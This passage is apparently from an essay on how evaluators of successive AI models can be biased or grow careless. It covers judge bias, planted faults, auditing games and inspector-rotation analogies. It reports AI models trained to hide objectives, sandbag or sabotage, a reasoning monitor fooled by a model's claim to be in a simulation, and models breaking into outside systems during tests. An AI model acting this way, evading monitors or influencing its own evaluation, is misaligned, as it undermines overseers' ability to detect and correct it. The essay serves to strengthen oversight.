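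The warning worked better here, cutting those switches to 7 of 163, and accuracy was the same with and without the wrong label. When GPT-4.1 was not shown the old label, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of errors it corrected from 21.6% to 36.9%, but showing the label brought the share back to 22.5%. Better reasoning can apparently make a judge more accurate without protecting it from the influence of an earlier verdict.

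### Favourable scores and newer judges

This experiment didn't test the effect of favourable past verdicts, which are what a judge would see for a lineage with a good record. Those verdicts might not lead a judge to overlook faults, even if a history of rejection leads it to find more.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) compared high and low anchors, in pairs such as 10 and 65, on questions like the one about African countries in the United Nations. High anchors mostly produced higher estimates, though the effect varied greatly in size. The six models were small and old, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and they estimated quantities instead of judging transcripts. The study therefore gives little idea of how much a good safety record would influence a current judge.

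How strongly a model anchors may also depend on its confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and remained susceptible when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. If AI judges behave the same way, an earlier verdict will influence them most on borderline transcripts.

The judges in Kapetanovic's experiment are also well behind today's. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from that year, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with irrelevant cues such as fake citations and claims that most people preferred the worse answer. Earlier judges were well known for changing their verdict when two answers swapped places, but the 2026 models hardly ever did.

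Lukassen's team found more bias in eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Several sided with the alleged majority. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The decision models cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language models, so evaluators may be tempted to use them to screen large numbers of transcripts.

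None of these tests gave a judge an earlier score. Newer judges may be less influenced by one, and a team can check this by having its own judge score the same 200 transcripts twice, once with a favourable earlier verdict and once without. The judge's explanations may not reveal the influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), older judges often changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant cues without mentioning them.

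Hiding the history from the judge also doesn't remove the expectations it acquired in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their built-in view. If evaluators broaden their definition of a failure for a new model, they need to check that the judge is applying the broader definition.

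### Judges that favour their own or related models

Models can be too lenient when they check work they have just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both as something the user had submitted in a fresh conversation and as the model's own earlier output.

In one test, models that rated software patches in a fresh conversation scored a working patch above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in its next turn and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak was its own action.

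Telling the model who had written the code made little difference to the bias, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. The bias depended mainly on where the action appeared in the conversation, so having the model judge the action in a new conversation largely avoids it. The bias was usually much weaker when a model judged other models' work. In the patch test, a judge that rated another model's work in the same format still got 99% of pairs right. A team that validates a judge only on other models' output could therefore badly overestimate how well the judge checks its own output.

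Starting a fresh conversation doesn't remove a judge's preference for familiar work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

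Adding the names reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, and removing the scoring rubric didn't reduce it. The gap also depends on whether the judge scores or ranks the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A team that looked only at the scores would have concluded that the model judged its own answers more harshly than other judges did. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't establish which judgments were correct, only that models and other judges disagree about the models' own answers.

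Whether a judge favours related models matters more for a model lineage. Ansari and colleagues found a gap of 1.27 places for models from the same developer, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) excluded those cases and studied four older model families. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from judges in the other families. Answers from the same family were also more predictable to the judge, and allowing for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. Familiarity may explain much of the preference, though the study doesn't establish cause.

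*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found no sign of this preference after adjusting scores from three model families against human ratings.

There is little direct evidence on how AI judges rate their successors. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been lenient towards its successor, but the check covered only 150 responses. If about 50 came from each of three models, the gap between the judges on Gemini 3 Pro is about four responses.

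Evidence on whether models overlook danger in their own output is also mixed. In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that four models missed more unsafe responses when judging their own output than a panel of four models did, with miss rates at least 11.4% higher. But the panel was a better judge in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate self-preference. The study's other figures allow a fairer comparison between each model and the other three on the same responses. GPT-5 correctly judged 76% of its own responses, while the other three averaged 83%. Grok-3 also did worse on its own responses than the others did, but Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better.

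### When one model tests the next

Developers also use models to build and repair tests, and a mistake in that work can affect every score. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software used to evaluate that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it, but said it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. That finding is less reassuring if any of the evidence came from software the model had helped repair.

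A model can unintentionally weaken a test of its successor. It may write test cases that leave out situations it handles badly, or scoring rules that treat its own habits as normal. If its successor shares those habits, the test and the judge can both miss the problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum commentary, raises this concern about Anthropic's assessment. The evaluators came largely from the same model family, it points out, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

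A model could also interfere deliberately. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) lists sabotage of safety research and poisoning of future models' training data among the ways a model could cause catastrophic harm. A model that writes tests for its successor would have a similar opportunity to interfere.

Evaluators can check that AI-written test software correctly scores transcripts with known verdicts, including serious failures. They can also have people write some test cases before seeing the model's suggestions. A model from another developer can review the code, and someone should record which model wrote or changed each part. If a model later turns out to have a fault, the team will know which tests to check.

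### When the judge changes

Developers replace their judges as new models arrive, so a score may change because the judge changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined this by having older and newer judges score the same research proposals. Qwen's newer judge was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a small check set and 0.73 on a larger pool.

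The order of the proposals changed too. Across three upgrades of open-weight models, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some would have changed if the same judge had scored them twice, but the upgrades added 12 to 35 percentage points. Mistral's newer judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different and relevant explanation for each one. A reader who sampled the explanations might not have noticed that the scores no longer distinguished most of the proposals.

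Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before relying on it. The result determines what to do:

| What the check finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Most scores are the same, or good and bad items get similar scores | Don't use the new judge |
| The order of items changes more than it does when one judge scores them twice | Keep the old judge, or rescore everything with the new one |
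| Scores rise or fall but the order holds | Convert old scores to the new scale |

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the procedure needs testing elsewhere. A smaller check can still be useful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that rescoring 20 essays caught four of the five shifts it examined. One judge also became unavailable partway through the study, so teams should rescore old outputs before they lose access to the old judge.

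Comparing successive models is more complicated if the new judge is built on the new model. Evaluators can separate some of the possible explanations for a change in scores by having both judges score both models. In this invented example, each judge reads 1,000 transcripts from each model.

| | Flagged by the old judge | Flagged by the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 9% |
| New model | 7% | 4% |

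The old judge finds a small improvement and the new judge finds a large one. The new judge flags more of the old model's transcripts, so it isn't simply more lenient. It may be overlooking faults that resemble its own, or it may understand the new model's work better and raise fewer false alarms. The two judges must disagree on at least 30 of the new model's transcripts, so people can read those and decide which explanation fits.

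A judge can also become less reliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where a fixed judge agrees less with people as the material it assesses changes. For example, a judge validated on a chatbot's short answers may do badly on a newer model's long coding sessions. Teams therefore have reason to check the judge again with each new model, even if they haven't changed the judge.

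### Choosing and checking the judges

Each score should come from a fresh conversation that contains only the instructions, the rubric and the transcript. As with human scorers, the team should bring in the history only after scoring. This takes little effort and works better than asking the judge to ignore what it has read, but it uses more computation because the judge has to read the instructions again each time.

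Using judges from several developers helps counter each judge's preference for models from its own family, which fresh conversations don't remove. It helps less with mistakes that all the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. It also cites evidence that panels of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

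If every available AI judge makes the same mistake, only people can reveal it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. A team that relied on agreement among AI judges could have wrongly concluded that the model described itself accurately.

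Evaluators therefore need a set of transcripts that people have labelled without seeing the AI verdicts. In the essay study, calibrating on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Safety teams may need more examples, because serious failures are rarer and more varied than essay grades. The set should include recent transcripts from the new model, especially borderline ones, and some older ones so that teams can compare judges over time.

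A team with little money should start with fresh conversations and a small set of human labels. It can then spend any remaining money on a second judge from another developer and have people review the transcripts on which the two judges disagree.

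## Measuring how much the evaluators miss

Evaluators who find nothing wrong with a model can't tell from that result how likely they were to catch a fault. Suppose they initially put the chance that a new model has a certain serious fault at 20%, and their tests show no sign of it. That chance falls to about 2% if they would catch such a fault 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if tiredness or habit has cut their detection rate to 30%.

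Anthropic faced this problem when it checked samples of its training data for conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent rerun flagged nothing either. The data may well have been clean, but a check that couldn't detect bad data would have given the same result. Anthropic could have tested this by adding 20 known bad examples to a sample. The clean results would have been reassuring if the check had caught 18 of them, but would have meant very little if it had caught two. The roadmap doesn't mention such a test.

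Planted faults are problems that someone inserts to see whether evaluators find them. A doctored transcript measures only how well evaluators read transcripts, while a model trained to misbehave also measures their test suite, because they first have to get the model to show the behaviour. If Mara's model deletes logs only when several copies share a task, doctored transcripts could show that she reads well, but they wouldn't reveal that her tests fail to trigger the deletions.

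### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have long planted faults in screeners' everyday work. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener checks the original image again, and if it hadn't, staff search the bag. Airports also hope that showing screeners threats more often will counter the prevalence effect.

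Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these false images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' detection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the false images also found more of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item, enough to turn a 79% chance into about 85%. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another, so this is the best evidence so far that planted faults measure a useful skill.

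Scores on false images are a poor guide to how many real threats screeners miss. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the false images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on false images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. This may be partly because many false images look artificial. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners considered about a third of the false images unrealistic.

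Scores on the false images also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport kept many of them from year to year, replacing about 10% or more annually. The study couldn't separate these explanations. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the scores became less useful for telling them apart. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a minimally reliable comparison, but in the last six months it took 189. The researchers advise airports to replace more images when the average score approaches 90%, starting with the easiest.

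The airport had no usable record of false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Some screeners could have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious of every bag. The study had no comparison group without false images, so it doesn't show whether those images help screeners catch more real threats. In breast screening, inserted cases had no advantage over double reading. Evaluation teams should therefore use planted faults mainly to measure detection and not count on them to improve it.

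### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. One unsuccessful team is too few to show that access made the difference, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a second 2025 game that also suggests access matters. When the auditors in that game could only prompt the models, they couldn't identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

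Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested something closer to an ordinary pre-release assessment. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent ran a lightweight form of the company's usual audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and got all of them right. Bowman estimated the chance of sabotage at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

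On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summaries left out the examples from the other two models, and those models' average scores were no worse than the harmless models' scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A team that reads only AI summaries can therefore miss problems that the AI flagged in individual transcripts.

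Five models are too few to measure an error rate. All three saboteurs were caught, but the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, and with no false alarms on the two harmless models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than a deceptive model might be, because nobody had trained them to hide. Bowman also knew that this was a game, and so had good reason to expect sabotage. An evaluator assessing the fifth apparently safe model in a lineage has much less reason to expect it.

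People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a version that AI investigators can repeat. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. The most effective tool used another model to write many varied texts for the model being investigated to continue.

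| Auditors | Access | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, 2025 | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts only for one | Three teams succeeded | Not measured |
| Bowman and an automated agent, 2026 | About 2,100 transcripts, two hours | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 0 of 2 harmless models |
| The automated agent alone | The same audit | 1 of 3 saboteurs | Not reported |
| AuditBench investigator | Chat | 35.5% of runs | Not scored |
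| AuditBench investigator with the best tool | Chat and text continuation | 58.0% of runs | Not scored |

An AuditBench run counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong, whereas a real team would have to investigate all ten. The success rate also depends on how the researchers created the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. A detection rate therefore reflects the planted flaws as well as the evaluators, so teams should compare rates only when the flaws are similar.

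One AuditBench experiment shows how an existing report can narrow a search. Some AI investigators could read summaries of an earlier automated audit of the same model. They succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than those without the summaries. When they read the summaries, they probed the model only about a third as many times, and in half of these runs they used the probes to test ideas from the earlier audit. Investigators with access to the summaries detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they detected excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Human evaluators could easily make the same mistake with an old system card, although it would describe the model's predecessor instead of the model itself.

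### How Anthropic has tested its own methods

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises "adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods" as part of its plans for models that could automate research, a threshold it says its models haven't reached. But it had set a separate goal of challenging its arguments about alignment, probably by running its assessment on models designed to be misaligned. In October 2026 it reported that it had done such tests and published the findings in its risk reports, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

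Some published tests cover only part of the process. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that red teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. One component can perform much better than the whole process. If software flags 90% of serious problems but staff recognise the danger in only 60% of those flags, the process catches 54%.

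Real faults can provide a harder test than invented ones. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught this behaviour. New monitors that block actions as they happen did so reliably. Another new monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

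Someone inventing a fault to plant might not have thought of such a persuasive excuse, so teams should use real incidents alongside planted faults. Real incidents may still make a monitor look better than it is, since its designers probably have the same incidents in mind.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Suppose a colleague plants 40 faults in the material for a new model and the team finds 28 of them, or 70%. The team also finds 14 real faults. If it detects real faults at the same rate, the total is about

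14 ÷ 0.70 = 20,

so about six remain undiscovered. With only 40 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 82%, which would put the total between 17 and 26. The planted faults should also appear about as often as real ones do, because common faults are easier to find.

A second method needs no planted faults. Two teams test the same model separately and then compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults. Its 15 would then be half of the total:

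20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. The estimate is sensitive to chance. If the lists had shared 12 faults, it would have been 25, with two undiscovered. If they had shared eight, it would have been about 38, with about 11 undiscovered.

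Anthropic's searches for the break-ins are a small real example. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff discovered while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Applying the overlap formula to the first and last searches gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, so none would remain to be found.

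That estimate deserves little confidence. By the last search, Anthropic already knew what kind of incident it was looking for, and it could have missed a break-in that left none of the signs the initial scan looked for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questioned whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because it had discovered the first incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

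### When the estimates are too low

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. If the team in the first example finds 70% of planted faults but only 50% of real ones, the 14 real faults it found imply a total of 28, so 14 remain undiscovered rather than six. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that deliberately trained flaws may leave clearer traces inside a model than problems that emerge gradually. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models. If subtle flaws are hard to produce on purpose, planted flaws will mostly show how well evaluators catch obvious ones.

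The overlap method has a similar weakness, because two teams with the same training and tools tend to find the same faults. Even teams that work independently will overlap more on the easy faults. Suppose a model has 20 easy faults, which each team finds 70% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each team finds about 18 faults, and about 10 are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 32 faults, when there are actually 60. If the teams instead divide the work, so that one tests hacking and the other tests flattery, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

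Teams can use planted faults to check the overlap method. Suppose two teams find 28 and 24 of 40 planted faults, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 31 planted faults, roughly three-quarters of the actual number. If the method underestimates real faults by the same proportion, an estimate of 30 should be closer to 39.

False alarms can distort the estimate too. If five of the first team's 20 finds turn out to be mistakes, and none of those five is on the second team's list, the estimate drops from 30 to about 23. Someone therefore needs to confirm each fault, decide which differently worded reports describe the same one, and check reports that don't match any planted fault. The AuditBench models, for example, kept any odd behaviors of the model they were built from, so an investigator's "wrong" guess could have described a real behavior.

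Both estimates cover only the kinds of failure that evaluators know how to look for. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise in which the evidence about whether the environment was real was mixed and the task had no permitted solution. Two teams using its existing tests would both have missed what its models did in that situation, and nobody would have known to plant that behaviour as a test fault. For failures that evaluators don't know to look for, the share of problems that outsiders find first is a better guide.

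### Repeating the measurement with each release

A single detection rate is hard to interpret, but a series of them can show whether evaluators are becoming less careful. For example, a team could look for 40 planted faults in each of five successive models and compare the detection rates.

| Release | Planted faults found, out of 40 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 70% |
| 2 | 26 | 65% |
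| 3 | 24 | 60% |
| 4 | 22 | 55% |
| 5 | 20 | 50% |

No change from one release to the next is large enough to attract attention. If the detection rate had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one between the first and last releases would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but a trend this strong across all five would arise only about 4% of the time. The team would need about 93 planted faults in each of two releases to have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 50%.

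If the faults become harder to spot, the detection rate will fall even if the evaluators are as careful as before. The team can avoid this by preparing 120 faults together and drawing 40 at random for each of the next three releases. It should also mix in harmless transcripts that someone has checked thoroughly, because it needs the false-alarm rate to tell whether evaluators now require more evidence before flagging a transcript or have become worse at telling faulty transcripts from harmless ones.

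Familiarity with the test faults can hide a decline in evaluators' ability to find new ones, as it may have done at the airport. A team could reuse a quarter of its faults and compare how often evaluators find the reused and new ones. If they still find 70% of the reused faults but only 50% of the new ones, they are probably remembering the reused ones.

With one release every 27 days, planting 40 faults per release means planting about 540 a year. If each takes two hours to prepare and check, the work would take up more than half of one person's job, though reusing some faults would save time. Training a model to have a hidden flaw takes much more work, so a developer could train one for each periodic risk report and rely on doctored transcripts in between. AI investigators like those in AuditBench can run on every release, but their results measure only how well the investigators work,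 not whether the people who read their reports are still alert.

The team should use the results to improve its process, not to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an airport screener. At the airport they studied, reaching that level took an average of 214 images per screener. Five evaluators sharing 40 planted faults would see only eight each.

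### Keeping the planted faults secret

Evaluators should know, as the airport screeners did, that some faults are planted, but not which ones or how many. The count should vary between releases so that nobody stops searching after finding the usual number. One or two people outside the evaluation team can choose the faults and lock a dated list of them before testing starts.

Doctored transcripts also have to look ordinary. Editing a real transcript from the new model is usually best, keeping its format, length and file dates. Before using the planted failures, the people who wrote them can show a colleague 20 pairs, each with one planted and one real failure, and ask which is planted. Someone who is guessing will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the planted failures differ from real ones in some recognizable way.

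Feedback can also make people careless. At an airport, once the system shows that it added no threat, a screener may assume the bag is safe, even though it could contain a real threat. Evaluators could instead dismiss a real fault as another exercise. They should write a full report on anything suspicious before asking the person with the list, and treat it as real until they have an answer. If a live test might be harming outside systems, they should stop it before asking.

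The person who holds the list of planted faults must remove all of them before the team reaches its verdict. The developer should keep the transcripts out of its training data, because a later model trained on them could recognise the exercise or copy the behaviour. A model trained to commit sabotage needs stronger precautions, including isolation from the developer's real code and systems.

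## Keeping, rotating or adding evaluators

When a team's detection rate falls from one model to the next, its manager can replace the evaluators, move them to other work for a while, or add more people. Newcomers have no earlier verdict to defend or routine to fall back on. But they don't know how the model normally behaves, where to find the right logs or whom to ask about a strange result, and releases are so close together that they have little time to learn.

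Nobody appears to have compared new and returning evaluators of AI models. The best evidence comes from field studies of people who inspect medical-device factories, inspect restaurants and audit company accounts. Newcomers did better in the factory and restaurant studies, while the audit study found little difference.

### Factories, restaurants and company accounts

George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah compared 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical device plants, from 2000 to 2006, with 2,863 product recalls. According to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57% higher after a third. Inspection results predicted later recalls well, but only if the investigator was new to the plant.

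The 21% figure is more trustworthy than the 57% figure because there is far less evidence about third visits than about second ones. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) lists 3,197 first visits, 1,285 second visits, 171 third visits and 114 fourth or later visits. One investigator had been to the same plant 16 times.

The agency did not assign investigators at random, so plants that kept the same investigator may have differed from the others. Ball and colleagues report several checks in the appendix. The result barely changed when they compared each investigator's inspections with one another, so lax investigators returning more often can't fully explain it. A plant's recent recalls and previous inspection result did not predict how often the same investigator came back. Plants whose products needed the strictest kind of approval got more repeat visits,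 but the main analysis adjusted for that.

Even if repeat visits do cause recalls, the plant managers may be the ones who become careless, rather than the investigator. Siemsen suggested that managers relax their standards once they know who is coming. AI developers could similarly fix the problems that a familiar evaluator always looks for and neglect the rest.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014 working paper, revised 2018) partly separates these explanations, using 426,831 restaurant inspections by 358 inspectors in Florida. Inspectors on their first visit to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than returning inspectors. Some of this gap arose because inspectors have different priorities and restaurants learn to satisfy the inspector they know. If the usual inspector worries about bathrooms, the owner cleans the bathroom and pays less attention to the fridge,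 where a new inspector may find many violations.

After adjusting for these differences, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors look harder the first time. Returning inspectors tend to concentrate on the places where they found problems before. The number of critical violations fell by about 18% of the average between an inspector's first and second visits, but by less than 1% between the second and third.

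Jin and Lee considered favouritism an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch of the agency set the amount, and an owner willing to pay a bribe would have had reason to offer it on the first visit. The gap also remained when they relied on changes of inspector linked to retirements and new hires in the district, which a single restaurant could hardly influence. The study's main weakness is that the true number of violations is unknown. Newcomers may have reported some things an experienced inspector would rightly have let pass, and the study did not test whether their extra reports prevented any illness.

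Company auditors show a different pattern. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) examined more than 3,300 clients of six large US audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another after five years. The data included 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of which happened because the partner had reached this limit. Gipper and colleagues judged audit quality by measures including corrections to published accounts, warnings about weak internal controls, and faults that the audit regulator found in the audits.

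On average, quality did not decline during a partner's five years, and a new partner brought little improvement. The sample was large enough to detect quite small effects on some measures. The one exception was that companies announced corrections to their accounts more often in the first two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner had found the old one's mistakes. These measures count only problems that somebody eventually discovered. Because the law limits partners to five years, the study also could not test what happens after ten.

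| | Device factories | Restaurants | Company audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who returned | One investigator | One inspector | The partner leading a team |
| Measure of quality | Later recalls | Violations reported | Corrected accounts, control warnings, faults in audits |
| Result | Recall risk up 21% after a second visit, 57% after a third | Newcomers report 27% more, or 13–18% after adjustment | No average decline over five years |
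| Main weakness | Few third visits, no random assignment | True number of violations unknown | No stays beyond five years |

### Why the results differ

Replacing an audit partner changes much less than replacing a restaurant inspector, because the new partner usually inherits the old one's team. Gipper and colleagues did see signs of a fresh look when a new lead partner arrived with a new review partner or senior manager. Corrections to accounts and adverse opinions on internal controls both became more likely. Clients that switched audit firms were also more likely to receive a warning about weak controls. But the regulator was more likely to find faults in the new firm's audits too, which suggests that some newcomers noticed more despite understanding less.

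New partners also worked longer hours in their first year, which may have made up for their unfamiliarity with the client and left average quality unchanged. An AI evaluator who joins a team three weeks before a release can't make up for inexperience that way, so managers should not expect a smooth handover unless they add time to the schedule.

The type of work probably matters too. Florida's inspectors fill in a 55-item form, which a trained newcomer can complete in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a new auditor needs much longer to understand a large company's accounts. Auditors also face more outside checks. A regulator inspects their work and investors may sue them, and either threat could keep a long-serving partner careful.

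A newcomer to AI evaluation has about as much to learn as a newcomer to an audit, but AI evaluation has fewer outside checks than auditing and is closer to factory inspection in that respect. A reasonable guess is that new evaluators would notice things that returning ones miss, but only after they had learned enough about the model and its test environment to recognise them.

The comparison is harder because AI models arrive quickly. An audit partner's fifth annual audit comes four years after the first, whereas an evaluator assessing one release every 27 days reaches a fifth assessment 108 days after the first. If repeating a task makes people careless, AI evaluators could be affected within a few months, but if the cause is knowing the other side for years, a whole year inside a developer might do little harm. The restaurant results point towards repetition, since the decline came mostly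 after a single visit, but those visits were about six months apart.

### How long nuclear inspectors stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide how long inspectors should stay at one site since 1978, when it began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They work at one plant every day and live nearby, which makes them the closest existing equivalent of an evaluator with a desk at an AI company. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) recounts how often the NRC had changed the limit on their stay by then, and the list below adds the latest change.

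| Year | Longest normal stay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–80 | 3 years | Preventing a loss of objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High moving costs made it hard to recruit and keep inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1997–98 | 7 years | Saving money on relocation, at first as a pilot |
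| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

The limit rose in 1981, in the late 1990s and in 2025, each time mainly because moving people was expensive or posts were hard to fill. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the most recent decision, in which the commissioners said the longer stay was meant to address staffing. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025), Hanson had argued that making inspectors move at least every seven years made it hard to recruit and retain them.

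These are good practical reasons, but they don't show that inspectors still notice as much in their tenth year as in their third. The NRC's staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The commissioners asked for a later review of the change, but only of its effect on recruitment and retention. A review of whether longer stays affect safety would need to compare what inspectors find in different years of their stay, preferably against the findings of a visiting inspector at the same plant.

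With shorter stays, inspectors spend a smaller share of their time fully familiar with the plant. Callan cites an estimate by government auditors that an inspector typically needs one to two years to get to know a plant fully. If it takes 18 months, an inspector with a three-year limit works at full proficiency for half of the stay, compared with 85% of a ten-year stay. Many inspectors also left long before they reached the limit. In November 1997, resident inspectors had been at their current plants for an average of 1.4 years and senior resident inspectors for 2.1 years. Those averages describe unfinished stays, so completed ones were longer, but 22% of the staff left the programme that year.

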